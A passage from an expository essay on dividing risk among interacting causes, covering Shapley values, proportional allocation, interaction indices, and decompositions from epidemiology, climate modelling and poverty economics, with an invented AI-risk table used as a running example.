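| Crude attributable fraction | 66% | 61% | 127% |
| Adjusted attributable fraction | 65% | 48% | 113% |
| Sequential, smoking removed first | 65% | 16% | 81% |
| Sequential, alcohol removed first | 33% | 48% | 81% |
| Average attributable fraction | 49% | 32% | 81% |

Smokers are more likely to drink, and adjusting for this lowers alcohol's attributable fraction by 13 percentage points and smoking's by only 1. *Attributable fraction for multiple risk factors* (Di Maso, Bravi and colleagues, 2019) reports the same comparison, with a joint attributable fraction of 81.12%.

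The two sequential rows break the 81% into three parts. Removing smoking prevents 33% of cases even after alcohol is removed, and removing alcohol prevents 16% even after smoking is removed. Removing either one would prevent the remaining 32%. The data determine the size of this shared part, but the averaging rule splits it equally, so smoking gets 33% + 16% = 49% and alcohol gets 16% + 16% = 32%.

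Di Maso accepts this limitation and says that average fractions do not represent the actual amount of disease due to each factor. Ending smoking in Italy would reduce oral cancer by about 65%, if the model is right and enough time passes. If drinking had already ended, the further fall would be 33% of the original cases, so smoking's average fraction of 49% is not the expected fall in either case.

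A cause's average fraction also depends on which other causes are in the analysis. Di Maso repeated the calculation with six factors, adding red meat, too few vegetables, too little fruit and a family history of the disease. The joint attributable fraction rose from 81% to 88%, while smoking's average fraction fell from 49% to 34% and alcohol's from 32% to 27%. The second analysis also adjusted for body weight and other characteristics, which may explain part of the change. But the method would produce some fall if smoking and diet reinforced each other, because it would then assign diet a share of cases it had previously divided only between smoking and alcohol.

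Some researchers don't divide the shared part among the causes. *Population attributable risk of tobacco and alcohol for upper aerodigestive tract cancer* (2011), a European study of cancers of the mouth, throat and gullet, attributes 29% of cases to smoking alone, less than 1% to alcohol alone and 44% to their joint effect.

### Proportional allocation

Patrick McElduff and colleagues proposed dividing the common part in proportion to the effect each cause has alone, rather than equally. They devised this method for people exposed to several risk factors at once, and Llorca and Delgado-Rodríguez extended it to whole populations. Di Maso describes this method and the Shapley value as the two basic models of fair profit-sharing in game theory.

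The Shapley value and proportional allocation give different results for Pearce and Greenland's figures on smoking and asbestos. Smoking alone would cause 9 of the 34 preventable lung cancer cases, asbestos alone would cause 4, and the other 21 require both. The Shapley value splits the 21 equally, which gives 19.5 cases to smoking and 14.5 to asbestos. Proportional allocation splits them in a 9 to 4 ratio, which gives about 23.5 to smoking and 10.5 to asbestos.

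Proportional allocation has some appeal here because smoking is the more dangerous exposure by itself, and one might think it should also get more of the joint cases. The rule also uses only the risk with no causes, with each cause alone and with all of them. For ten causes, that is 12 entries from the risk table instead of 1,024, which is an advantage if most of the entries describe worlds that nobody has observed.

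With two causes, both rules give the larger share to the cause that produces more risk alone, but with three or more they can rank the causes differently. In the invented AI example, misalignment alone produces 3 points of risk, misuse 1 and competitive pressure 0.

| Cause | Shapley value | Proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|
| M | 5.33 | 7.5 |
| U | 1.83 | 2.5 |
| R | 2.83 | 0 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

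Competitive pressure drops from second place to last under proportional allocation, which always gives nothing to a pure amplifier, however much risk it adds to other causes. It would still get nothing if the rule used the whole risk table and divided each joint part in proportion to what the causes in it do alone, because competitive pressure does nothing alone. Misalignment would then get 7.75 points and misuse 2.25.

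The first objection to proportional allocation is that it ignores most of the information about how causes interact. If misalignment and competitive pressure together produced 3 points of risk instead of 7, competitive pressure would add much less risk when combined with misalignment, but the proportional shares wouldn't change as long as the total stayed at 10.

The other objection to proportional allocation is that it began as a rule of thumb whose properties nobody had fully examined. Epidemiologists have worked out the Shapley value's properties, by contrast, and found that they suit comparisons of disease risk. Di Maso describes one called marginal rationality. Under this property, a cause should get a larger share in one population than in another if it adds more to the disease there, regardless of which other causes have already been removed.

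The Shapley value has this property because it averages those additions. Proportional allocation can violate it. For example, two populations might both have 20 cases of a lung disease per 1,000 people, some from unknown causes.

| Cases per 1,000 people (invented) | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown causes | 6 | 13 |
| Added by smoking alone | 2 | 1 |
| Added by dust alone | 6 | 0 |
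| Added by smoking and dust together | 14 | 7 |
| Smoking's share, Shapley | 5 | 4 |
| Smoking's share, proportional | 3.5 | 7 |

Smoking adds 2 cases without dust and 8 with it in the first population, but only 1 and 7 in the second, so it does more harm in the first by either measure. Proportional allocation nevertheless assigns smoking twice as many cases in the second population, because dust causes no cases alone there and so gets no share of the joint cases. A government that used these shares to decide where to campaign against smoking would choose the wrong population.

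Di Maso also describes internal marginal rationality, which compares two causes within one population. If one cause always adds more than the other, whatever else is present, it should get the larger share. Under this property, misalignment must rank above competitive pressure in the AI example, and it does under both the Shapley value and proportional allocation. But the property doesn't determine whether misuse or competitive pressure should come second. Misuse adds 1 point more than competitive pressure when each acts alone, but competitive pressure adds 3 points more when misalignment is already present. The Shapley value gives these two comparisons equal weight, which puts competitive pressure ahead by 1 point, while proportional allocation uses only the first and so puts misuse ahead.

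## Reporting what causes do jointly: interaction terms and indices

The Shapley value and proportional allocation rank competitive pressure differently because they divide the same joint risk by different rules. An analyst can avoid choosing a rule by leaving joint risk undivided, as in the European study that attributed 44% of cancers to tobacco and alcohol together. With three or more causes, the analyst then has to report a separate figure for each combination.

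### Recovering the terms from the risk table

An interaction term is the part of the risk that arises only when a given set of causes is present together. The earlier breakdown of the invented 10 points consisted of such terms, including 4 points for misalignment (M) and competitive pressure (R). To calculate that figure from the risk table, take the risk with both present and subtract what each produces alone:

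v(M and R) − v(M) − v(R) = 7 − 3 − 0 = 4

Three causes need another step. The risk with M, R and misuse (U) is 10 points. Subtracting the entries for the three pairs (4, 7 and 2) removes everything that one or two causes can produce. But each cause belongs to two pairs, so this subtracts its own risk twice. Adding the entries for single causes (3, 1 and 0) back once corrects the mistake:

10 − (4 + 7 + 2) + (3 + 1 + 0) = 1

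Mathematicians call this procedure inclusion and exclusion, or Möbius inversion. For any set of causes S, the formula is:

interaction term of S = the sum, over all sets T within S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The sets T include S itself and the empty set. The example has seven terms.

| Causes that must all be present | Interaction term |
|---|---|
| M | 3 |
| U | 1 |
| R | 0 |
| M and U | 0 |
| M and R | 4 |
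| U and R | 1 |
| M, U and R | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

These terms contain the same information as the risk table, because adding up the terms for every subset of S gives v(S). *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens) gives formulas for converting between these two forms and several others.

The terms make some calculations easier. Removing a cause eliminates every term that includes it, so removing R lowers the risk by 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, an attributable fraction of 60%. The terms also show the double counting behind the total of 170%, which includes each pair's term twice and the three-cause term three times: 4 + (2 × 5) + (3 × 1) = 17 points.

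### How the Shapley value splits each term

Shapley's conditions imply that each term is split equally among the causes in it. Averaging over all the orders in which the causes could arrive gives the same split. The 4 points that need both M and R appear when the later of the two arrives, and each is later in half of the orders. If a term needs three causes, each is the last of the three to arrive in a third of the orders.

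Misalignment would produce more than half of its 5.33 points on its own, whereas all of competitive pressure's 2.83 points come from risk it creates jointly with other causes. Competitive pressure's 28% share doesn't show this. A hazard that caused 2.83 points of risk independently of other causes would also get 28%, but it would call for a different policy. Solving misalignment and misuse would make competitive pressure harmless but wouldn't reduce the risk from the independent hazard. Removing competitive pressure would prevent 6 points of risk, while removing the independent hazard would prevent only 2.83.

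Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, likewise object that the Shapley value in general measures what a player adds on average but doesn't show why that average is large.

Climate scientists arrived at the same arithmetic while working on a different problem. They often change several conditions in a climate model at once, such as carbon dioxide, ice sheets and vegetation, and want to know how much each change contributed. In 1993, Stein and Alpert proposed calculating the interaction terms. Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factor separation of numerical simulations*, compared two ways to give each condition a single figure. One averages over the orders in which the conditions could change, and the other splits each interaction term equally among the conditions involved. They showed that the results are identical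 for up to four conditions and conjectured that this holds for any number.

*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, September 2026) proved the conjecture by showing that both methods are formulas for the Shapley value. Game theorists had long known that these formulas agree because, as explained above, every member of a set is equally likely to come last in a random order.

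Jansma also distinguishes decomposition, which means finding all the interaction terms, from attribution, which means giving one number to each factor. The risk table settles the decomposition, because only one set of terms reproduces it. Attribution also needs a rule for splitting the terms. If the risk table in the example is right, 4 points of risk need both misalignment and competitive pressure, but each cause is responsible for 2 of them only under a rule that splits the term equally. Other rules exist, such as the one in Belahcen and Mussard's *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), which can give more credit to a factor that makes an interaction possible. It is debatable whether an equal split suits the causes of a catastrophe.

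Jansma tested the methods on a simplified climate model with 14 influences, including carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic eruptions. The outcome was the amount by which warming exceeds 2°C, summed over the years to 2100, in a high-emissions scenario. All 14 influences together produce 141.3 degree-years, but their separate effects sum to only 108.9. The other 23% is the net effect of interactions, which may include larger positive and negative terms that partly cancel. A threshold makes some interaction almost inevitable, because an influence that causes less than 2°C of warming by itself adds nothing to the outcome unless others help raise the total above 2°C.

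Finding every interaction term took 16,384 runs of the model, one for each combination of causes. Estimating only the Shapley values took far fewer. By sampling random orders together with their reverses, Jansma typically got within about half a degree-year of all 14 values using 546 runs. This sampling doesn't recover the individual interaction terms, so the full decomposition still requires all 16,384 runs.

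### Adding causes or removing them

The interaction terms also depend on the analyst's starting point. The terms above start from a world with none of the causes and measure the risk that each combination adds. The analyst can also start from the actual world and measure the risk that disappears when causes are removed. Grabisch and colleagues call this the dual representation.

In the example, the terms for M, U and R are now 8, 3 and 6, the falls in risk from removing each one alone. The term for M and R is −5, whereas it was 4 under Mason and Tu's method of partitioning. The term for M and U is −1, the term for U and R is −2, and the three-cause term is 1. The total is again 10.

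The two sets of terms are consistent. When two causes reinforce each other in producing risk, the benefits of removing each one overlap, because removing either prevents the catastrophes that need both. Splitting each new term equally among its causes also gives the same Shapley values as before. Misalignment, for instance, gets 8 − 1/2 − 5/2 + 1/3 = 5.33. But a figure reported only as "the interaction between misalignment and competitive pressure" is ambiguous, because it could refer to adding the causes or removing them.

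### Averaging over the other causes

The interaction term for M and R is their extra joint effect when misuse is absent, which is 4 points. When misuse is already present, adding both raises the risk from 1 to 10, an increase of 9 points. M alone would raise it by 3 and R alone by 1, so the extra effect is 5 points. An interaction index averages these extra effects over the possible combinations of other causes to give one number for the pair.

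Grabisch and Roubens describe the Shapley interaction index, which gives equal weight to every possible number of other causes. In the example there is only one other cause, absent or present, so the index for M and R is the average of 4 and 5, or 4.5. It is 1.5 for U and R and 0.5 for M and U. (Their Banzhaf interaction index gives every set of other causes the same weight instead. With three causes, the results for pairs are the same.) The index can also be calculated from the interaction terms:

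Shapley interaction index of S = the sum, over all sets T that contain S, of [interaction term of T] / (|T| − |S| + 1)

A positive index for a pair means that the two causes reinforce each other on average. The size of the index is how much the presence of one cause raises the other's Shapley value. For example, misalignment's Shapley value would be 7.5 points if competitive pressure were always present and 3 points if it were always absent, so the index is 4.5 points. The presence of misalignment raises competitive pressure's Shapley value by the same amount.

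But these indices don't add up to the total risk. The index for a single cause is its ordinary Shapley value, and these values already sum to the full 10 points. The pairs add another 6.5 points and the set of all three adds 1, for a total of 17.5. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, show that the excess can grow with the number of causes. If a 10-point risk arose only when ten causes were all present, the indices for the 45 pairs would sum to 50 points.

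They propose the Shapley–Taylor index to fix this. The analyst chooses the largest size of set to report, called the order of explanation. At order two, each single cause gets the risk it produces alone: 3 for M, 1 for U and 0 for R. Each pair gets its extra effect given the causes that arrive before both members, averaged over all orders of arrival. For M and R, the extra effect is 5 in the third of orders where U precedes both and 4 in the rest, so their index is (4 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4.33. The index is 1.33 for U and R and 0.33 for M and U, and the six numbers sum to 10.

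The Shapley–Taylor index splits every larger interaction term among the pairs within it. Each pair gets a third of the point that arises only when all three causes are present. Misalignment and misuse therefore have an index of 0.33, although they have no joint effect when they are the only causes present. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the values for the largest sets reported include the interactions of all larger sets.

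### Choosing the numbers that best reproduce the table

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead choose the reported numbers so that a reader can estimate the risk for any set of causes by adding up the numbers for the causes and pairs within it. Their index minimises the squared errors of these estimates, with weights that depend on the size of the set, and must give exactly the right risk when no causes are present and when all of them are. If the report gives only one number per cause, the index gives each cause its Shapley value.

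The Shapley value still fits the example poorly. The values for M and U add up to an estimated risk of 7.17 points in a world without competitive pressure, where the actual risk is 4. In a world with only competitive pressure, the estimate is 2.83 points and the actual risk is 0.

Adding a term for each pair of causes greatly improves the fit. Faith-Shap gives 2.83 for M, 0.83 for U and −0.17 for R, plus 0.5 for the pair M and U, 4.5 for M and R, and 1.5 for U and R. These values also sum to 10, and they match every entry in the risk table to within 0.17 points. The Shapley–Taylor index matches the table exactly for single causes but overstates the risk of each pair by 0.33, so its squared errors sum to twice those of Faith-Shap.

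| | M | U | R | M and U | M and R | U and R | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction terms | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Shapley interaction index | 5.33 | 1.83 | 2.83 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 17.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 1.33 | | 10 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 2.83 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | | 10 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

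Faith-Shap fits better, but its figure for a single cause is no longer the risk that cause produces alone. A policymaker who read that competitive pressure contributes −0.17 might conclude that a race makes the world slightly safer when nothing else is wrong, but the risk table contains no such effect. The figure is negative because Faith-Shap approximates a three-cause interaction with terms for at most two causes.

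Shapley's conditions don't determine which index to use. Only one rule for dividing risk among individual causes satisfies them, but Tsai and colleagues explain that several indices satisfy the versions for interactions, including the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap. The Shapley interaction index satisfies every condition except the requirement that its values add up to the total.

Tsai and colleagues criticise the Shapley–Taylor index with an example of 11 people working on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger group produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group because some pairs don't get along. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as though the pairs worked well together. Because a single person's output is zero, the index assigns the full team's output entirely to the pairs. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each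 pair −0.09, which is much closer to how the team works.

Faith-Shap can mislead as well. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss majority voting, where nothing happens until at least half the voters agree. A similar AI case is a company with three safeguards, where any one failure is harmless, any two create a risk of 6 points, and a third adds nothing. The Shapley–Taylor index gives 2 points to each pair of failures and nothing to single failures, as one would hope. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give each pair 0, and Faith-Shap assigns 2 points to each single failure. Faith-Shap's figures minimise the errors across the table, but a reader who took them literally would miss that the danger comes entirely from combinations of failures.

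### Negative terms and substitutes

An interaction term is negative when causes can substitute for each other. In the earlier example, companies A and B produce 5 and 4 points of risk alone, and the pair's term was −3. Together they produce 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 points, which is still more than either produces alone. The 5 and the 4 both include the catastrophes that either company would have caused without the other, and the −3 corrects for this double counting.

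With more causes, a negative term may not correspond to anything a reader can picture. In the three-safeguard example, each pair of failures has an interaction term of 6. These terms sum to 18, so the term for all three failures must be −12 to bring the total back to 6. Yet once two safeguards have failed, the third failure leaves the risk unchanged rather than reducing it by 12 points.

Substitutes may be common in practice. When Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a model that predicts house prices, most of the influential pairs of features were substitutes, probably because the features were correlated and so carried much of the same information. Items on a list of AI risks could overlap in the same way. If "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons" describe many of the same catastrophes, a negative term between them may reflect the wording of the list more than any effect they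 have on each other.

An index can also be near zero because positive and negative effects cancel. Two companies might substitute for each other under strict regulation but, without it, reinforce each other by racing. Averaging over both situations could produce an index of zero even though the pair interacts strongly in each.

### How much of the table to publish

With n causes, there are 2^n − 1 interaction terms. Three causes have 7, five have 31 and ten have 1,023. The 24 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel would have 16,777,215. Reporting only single causes and pairs cuts this to 55 numbers for ten causes and 300 for 24.

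The terms for large sets are also the hardest to estimate, because each one combines many entries from the risk table and their errors can accumulate. If an expert raises v(M and R) in the example from 7 to 8 and changes nothing else, the term for M and R rises from 4 to 5 and the three-cause term falls from 1 to 0. No Shapley value changes by more than a third of a point. Nobody can tell a 7% risk from an 8% risk in a hypothetical world, so even the sign of a three-cause term would usually be a guess.

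For three or four causes, it makes sense to publish the whole risk table or all the interaction terms. Readers can then calculate any attributable fraction or Shapley value, and critics can point to the entries they dispute.

A longer list of causes needs a truncated report. An index of order two is one option, but it spreads the larger interactions over smaller sets, where readers can't distinguish them from the effects of those sets. It seems better to give the exact terms for single causes and pairs and add the rest into one remainder. In the AI example, the terms would be 3, 1 and 0 for the single causes and 0, 4 and 1 for the pairs, with a remainder of 1. A large remainder would mean that interactions among three or more causes contribute a lot, although a small one could still hide terms that cancel out. For ten causes, this report needs 57 entries from the risk table instead of 1,024.

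Apart from the entry for the actual world, those entries describe worlds with at most two causes, most of which would look nothing like the present. An analyst could instead start from the actual world and report the effects of removing one or two causes: 8, 3 and 6 for the single causes, −1, −5 and −2 for the pairs, and a remainder of 1. This requires the same number of entries, but with ten causes, nearly all the hypothetical worlds would still contain eight or nine of them, which makes those worlds easier to imagine. It also gives the attributable fractions directly, but the negative numbers need explaining.

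A single split, such as 53% for misalignment, 18% for misuse and 28% for competitive pressure, is the easiest to read but contains the least information. The same percentages would also fit a world in which the three causes never interact and removing competitive pressure lowers the risk by 28% instead of 60%. Someone who has to divide a bill may still need the split. Most other readers would find it more useful to know that misalignment alone accounts for 3 of the 10 points of risk, misuse alone accounts for 1, and the other 6 arise only when competitive pressure combines with one or both of the other causes.

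## What counts as removing a cause: lessons from poverty and inequality

In the invented risk table, removing competitive pressure means ending it completely. Economists who study poverty can't always remove a cause that way. To measure how much a rise in average income reduced poverty, they need to compare the present with something more useful than a world where average income is zero, and their choice affects the answer.

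In a 1999 draft published in 2013, the economist Anthony Shorrocks proposed one procedure for all such problems. The analyst lists the factors behind an outcome and states what removing each one means, then fills in the equivalent of a risk table for poverty or inequality and computes Shapley values. Many older methods worked only for particular statistics or left a residual, a part of the outcome assigned to no factor.

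*A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, August 2025), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists more than a dozen recent uses of the procedure. Economists have applied it to differences in wealth between races, the take-up of disability insurance and the explanatory power of regressions. Audoly and colleagues still think too few economists use it.

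### Growth, redistribution and the residual

Poverty can fall because average income rises or because poor people get a larger share of total income. Ravallion and Datt (1991), in *Growth and Redistribution Components of Changes in Poverty Measures*, set out to separate the two. Zhang and Wan (2006), in *Poverty Reduction in China*, define the growth component as the change in poverty when average income changes but everyone's share stays the same, and the redistribution component as the change in poverty when the shares change but the average doesn't.

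Consider an invented village of five people, where anyone with less than $10 a day is poor.

| Average income | Distribution | Daily incomes in dollars (invented) | Poverty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 40% |
| new | old | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 20% |
| old | new | 4, 6, 6, 14, 30 | 60% |
| new | new | 6, 9, 9, 21, 45 | 60% |

Only the first and last rows show situations that actually occurred. Average income rose by half, yet poverty went up by 20 percentage points. Datt and Ravallion measure both components from the same reference year. With the old year as the reference, growth lowers poverty by 20 points and redistribution raises it by 20, so the components cancel and the residual equals the whole increase. With the new year as the reference, growth has no effect, redistribution adds 40 points, and the residual is −20 points.

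The residual arises because the effect of growth depends on the distribution. Growth lifts the person on $8 over the poverty line under the old distribution, but under the new one the poor are too far below the line for the same growth to lift any of them over it.

The residual disappears if the analyst changes one thing at a time. Changing average income first gives −20 for growth and +40 for redistribution, while changing the distribution first gives 0 and +20. Zhang and Wan call the two results "equally arbitrary or equally justified". Shorrocks's procedure averages them. Write P(μ, L) for the poverty rate with average income μ and distribution L, and use 0 for the old year and 1 for the new:

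growth component = ½ [P(μ1, L0) − P(μ0, L0)] + ½ [P(μ1, L1) − P(μ0, L1)]

redistribution component = ½ [P(μ0, L1) − P(μ0, L0)] + ½ [P(μ1, L1) − P(μ1, L0)]

In the village, growth gets −10 points and redistribution +30, which add up to the actual increase of 20.

Zhang and Wan used these formulas to find out why poverty in China stopped falling in the late 1990s although the economy was growing fast. They concluded that rising inequality and stagnant household incomes were both responsible. In the early 1990s, growth and a more favourable distribution had both helped the rural poor. They rightly call these "proximate causes", since the calculation can't show what made inequality rise.

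They also checked whether their conclusions held under other definitions of poverty, which can matter a great deal. In one small example, four people's incomes go from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 2, 2, 2 and 4, with a poverty line of 2.5. The average income stays the same, so any change in poverty comes from redistribution. The proportion who are poor rises from 50% to 75%, but the average shortfall across all four people falls from 20% to 15% of the poverty line. Redistribution therefore increased poverty by one measure and reduced it by the other. A cause of AI catastrophes could similarly make them more frequent but less deadly. Its share of the probability of catastrophe would then be positive, while its share of expected deaths might be negative.

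### Whether averaging is arbitrary

Datt and Ravallion knew that averaging over the two reference years would remove the residual, but they considered this arbitrary. Shorrocks replied that the average is the Shapley value for two factors. It follows if the components must add up exactly and there is no reason to treat growth and redistribution differently.

His reply justifies giving the two orders equal weight, but it doesn't show that the components need to add up. The residual of 20 points in the village is an interaction term, and averaging the figures to −10 and +30 hides it. Economists still use both approaches. DASP's *Decomposition Modules*, part of a software package for studying income distribution, let the user choose between Datt and Ravallion's method and the Shapley value. *DRDECOMP* (Azevedo, Castañeda and Sanfelice, 2012) provides a program that computes the Shapley version.

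Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, raise a sharper form of the objection. They study the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which divides a gap between two groups into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics affect the outcome. In one example, among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the in-hospital death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition on arrival add 2.1 points to this gap if the analyst uses the relationship between condition and death found in women, but subtract 0.7 points if the analyst uses the one found in men.

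The average, +0.7 points, doesn't show the disagreement about whether the men's condition made things worse or better. That disagreement may be partly noise in this case, because neither the −0.7 nor the gap differs significantly from zero. Quintero and colleagues made 139 overlapping subsets of the data and found at least one reversal of sign in 27 of them with ordinary linear regression, but only two were significant at the 5% level. More sophisticated statistics evidently don't remove the problem, since TabPFN, a large pretrained model, produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

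They recommend always reporting the results from both reference groups. This is easy with two factors, and even with six or ten, a report could give each factor's smallest and largest effect beside its average. Audoly and colleagues favour the average, but they praise one study of retirement savings for showing how its results change when the factors are taken in other orders.

### Removing an income or only its inequality

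Shorrocks's procedure requires the analyst to define what removing a cause means. For income inequality, there are at least two sensible definitions. The analyst can set a source of income to zero for everyone, or give everyone the average amount from it, which removes only the differences between people.

Suppose two people earn wages of $10 and $30, and the government pays each of them another $20. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income, is 0.25 for the wages alone and 0.125 for total incomes. It is zero for the government payments alone and, by convention, zero if nobody has any income.

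If removing a source means setting it to zero, adding the payment changes inequality by 0 when it comes first and by −0.125 when it comes after wages. Its Shapley value is the average of these, −0.0625, which is −50% of the inequality, and wages account for 150%. If removing a source means equalising it, removing the payment changes nothing because everyone already receives the same amount, so the payment accounts for 0% and wages for 100%.

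Both answers are correct. A government considering abolishing the payment would want the first, since abolition would double the Gini index. Someone who wants to know which differences in income make people unequal would want the second. Economists disagree about whether a share of zero is acceptable for an equal payment. Some critics wanted to abandon an older method of dividing the Gini index because it gives this result, but Urban (2022) defends the method.

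In real data, the choice between the two meanings can matter more than anything else in the analysis. Sastre and Trannoy (2000), in *Shapley Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, applied both to 1995 household incomes in the United Kingdom.

| Source | Share of total income | Share of inequality if the source vanishes | Share of inequality if the source is equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 71.8% | 24.9% | 83.6% |
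| Capital income | 11.4% | 60.9% | 11.8% |
| Transfers | 16.8% | 14.2% | 4.6% |

Capital looks like the main cause of British inequality in the third column, but wages do in the fourth. Capital's large share in the third column probably comes from hypothetical cases in which households have little income except from capital. Many households have no capital income, so inequality in those cases is extreme. In American data from 1994, the same method gives earnings a share slightly below zero.

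Sastre and Trannoy prefer equalising because they think it fits the idea of inequality better and because their results changed much less when they merged or split the income sources. That stability is convenient, but it is weak evidence that the method measures the right thing. Neither version describes what would happen if people actually lost their wages. Many would then claim benefits, but both calculations hold transfers fixed when earnings are removed or equalised, even though Sastre and Trannoy concede that transfers depend on earnings.

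Equalising doesn't carry over well to catastrophes. An inequality index measures only differences, so it falls to zero when everyone is equal, but a risk can remain when its causes are equal. Suppose that three AI companies cause separate risks of 4, 3 and 2 points. If removing a company means closing it, their shares are 4, 3 and 2. If it means moving the company to the industry's average of 3 points, their shares are 1, 0 and −1, and all 9 points of risk remain. A regulator could use the second set to find the companies that are worse than average, but if all the companies were equally reckless, every share would be zero.

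### How far to remove competitive pressure

A world with no rivalry between AI companies or between states is hard to imagine, so a milder race might be a more useful comparison. Suppose competitive pressure (R) adds half as much risk in the milder race as it does now. Each entry without R in the risk table then moves halfway towards the matching entry with R.

| Other causes present | Risk if R is ended | Risk if R is halved | Risk with R as it is now |
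|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| misalignment (M) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| misuse (U) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| M and U | 4 | 7 | 10 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

This is equivalent to halving every interaction term that contains R. For example, of the 4 points that needed both M and R, 2 still disappear when R is reduced to the milder level. The other 2 now arise whenever M is present, so they are attributed to M alone. The new Shapley values are 6.42 for M, 2.17 for U and 1.42 for R. The share of competitive pressure falls from 28% to 14%, although the actual world has not changed and the risk is still 10 points.

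An analyst could just as well object to the reference level for misalignment. Perhaps nobody can guarantee aligned systems, and research could at best halve the risk that misalignment adds, alone or in combination with other causes. If we apply this limit to M and again assume that R can be ended completely, competitive pressure is the largest cause.

| What removal means | M | U | R | Risk that remains |
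|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three causes end | 5.33 | 1.83 | 2.83 | 0 |
| R is halved, M and U end | 6.42 | 2.17 | 1.42 | 0 |
| M is halved, R and U end | 2.67 | 1.92 | 3.92 | 1.5 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

In these examples, a cause's Shapley value is proportional to how much of its effect we imagine removing. The rest is assigned to the causes it interacts with or left unassigned. Comparing the shares of two causes therefore makes sense only if we have removed both to a comparable extent, and it is unclear what "comparable" means when one cause is a race between companies and the other is a flaw in the goals of AI systems. Epidemiologists can give their reference levels in units, such as micrograms of beta-carotene a day, but an analyst studying competitive pressure would have to describe the alternative in words, which two experts could easily read differently.

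Removing every cause completely treats them all alike, but it bases the shares of the causes people can least affect on changes that will never happen. Using levels that governments could realistically achieve avoids this, but the shares then depend partly on what is politically possible. An easily regulated cause would get a larger share than an equally dangerous one that nobody knows how to reduce. I wouldn't rely on either set of shares unless the reference levels were printed beside them.

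### Risk that remains when every listed cause is gone

In the last row of the table, 1.5 points remain because misalignment can't go below half its present effect. Risk can also remain because the list of causes is incomplete. For instance, the ten risk factors in Ferguson and colleagues' study of stroke account for 88.6% of the cases, so the other 11.4% would occur without any of them.

Shapley values leave out this remainder, but they include Datt and Ravallion's residual, which came from two listed factors interacting.

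Audoly and colleagues' note shows how easy this is to overlook. They first state that the contributions add up to the whole outcome, but in a worked example with three variables and a constant, the contributions add up to the outcome minus the constant. The constant is the value of the outcome when every variable is at its reference level, and the first statement is true only if that value is zero. It is zero in another of their examples, which divides the explanatory power of a regression, because a regression without variables explains nothing.

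Suppose that 2 points of AI risk come from unlisted causes that don't interact with the three listed ones, which brings the total to 12 points. The Shapley values of the listed causes don't change, but competitive pressure now accounts for 24% of the total instead of 28%, and the unlisted causes account for 17%. An analyst who divides only the 10 removable points still gets 28% for competitive pressure. Either percentage is fine as long as readers know which total it refers to.

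Treating the remainder as a fourth cause called "other" gives it the same 2 points here, but only because we assume it doesn't interact with the other three. If an unlisted cause, such as weak computer security, makes misalignment more dangerous, the 10 points already include its effect, and the listed causes get the credit for it. A small remainder therefore doesn't prove that the list is nearly complete.

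### Negative shares

A factor's share can be negative even when the outcome never is. In the earlier example, the Gini index was never negative, yet the equal payment got −50%. Audoly and colleagues warn in a footnote that one can read a contribution as a proportion of the outcome only if the outcome is never negative, because otherwise some contributions may be negative and the proportions can mislead. That warning is sound, but ruling out negative shares requires the stronger condition that adding a factor never lowers the outcome, whatever other factors are present.

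Risk tables for AI could easily break this condition. Suppose that AI hacking tools alone create a risk of 6 points and that AI systems for defending computers reduce it to 4. If an analyst lists both as factors, hacking tools get 5 points and defences get −1, or 125% and −25% of the actual risk. A pie chart can't show these shares, and readers might not understand how a factor can cause 125% of a risk.

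If the analyst treats the defences as part of the background, hacking tools get 4 points, or 100%. That seems the better choice for a list of causes, provided the analyst reports separately how much risk the defences prevent. Removing the defences would raise the risk by 2 points, but their Shapley value is a reduction of only 1 point, because in half of the orders the analyst removes the hacking tools first, which leaves nothing to defend against.

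Sastre and Trannoy accept negative shares for unemployment benefits and private transfers, which one would expect to reduce inequality. But when a variant of their method gives capital income a negative share, they call the result odd and reject the variant. They are also uncomfortable when, in a two-stage version of the calculation, including taxes lowers capital income's share of British inequality from 5.5% to −2.7%. Their reaction is understandable, but analysts who keep only the methods that confirm their expectations can't learn much about the causes from the shares.

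Like an interaction index, a share can be near zero because large effects cancel out. For example, publishing an AI model so that anyone can run it might increase the risk of misuse and reduce the risk that one company seizes power by a similar amount. Its share would then be near zero, like that of something that makes no difference.

### Classifying the same risk twice

Shorrocks also considered cases where analysts classify the same poor people in several ways, for example by region and by household size. Removing a category means eliminating the poverty of everyone in it. He showed that with n classifications, each one gets exactly 1/n of total poverty, whatever the data.

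The same thing happens if we classify 10 points of AI risk by who causes the catastrophe and also by how it happens.

| | Cyberattack | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| States | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

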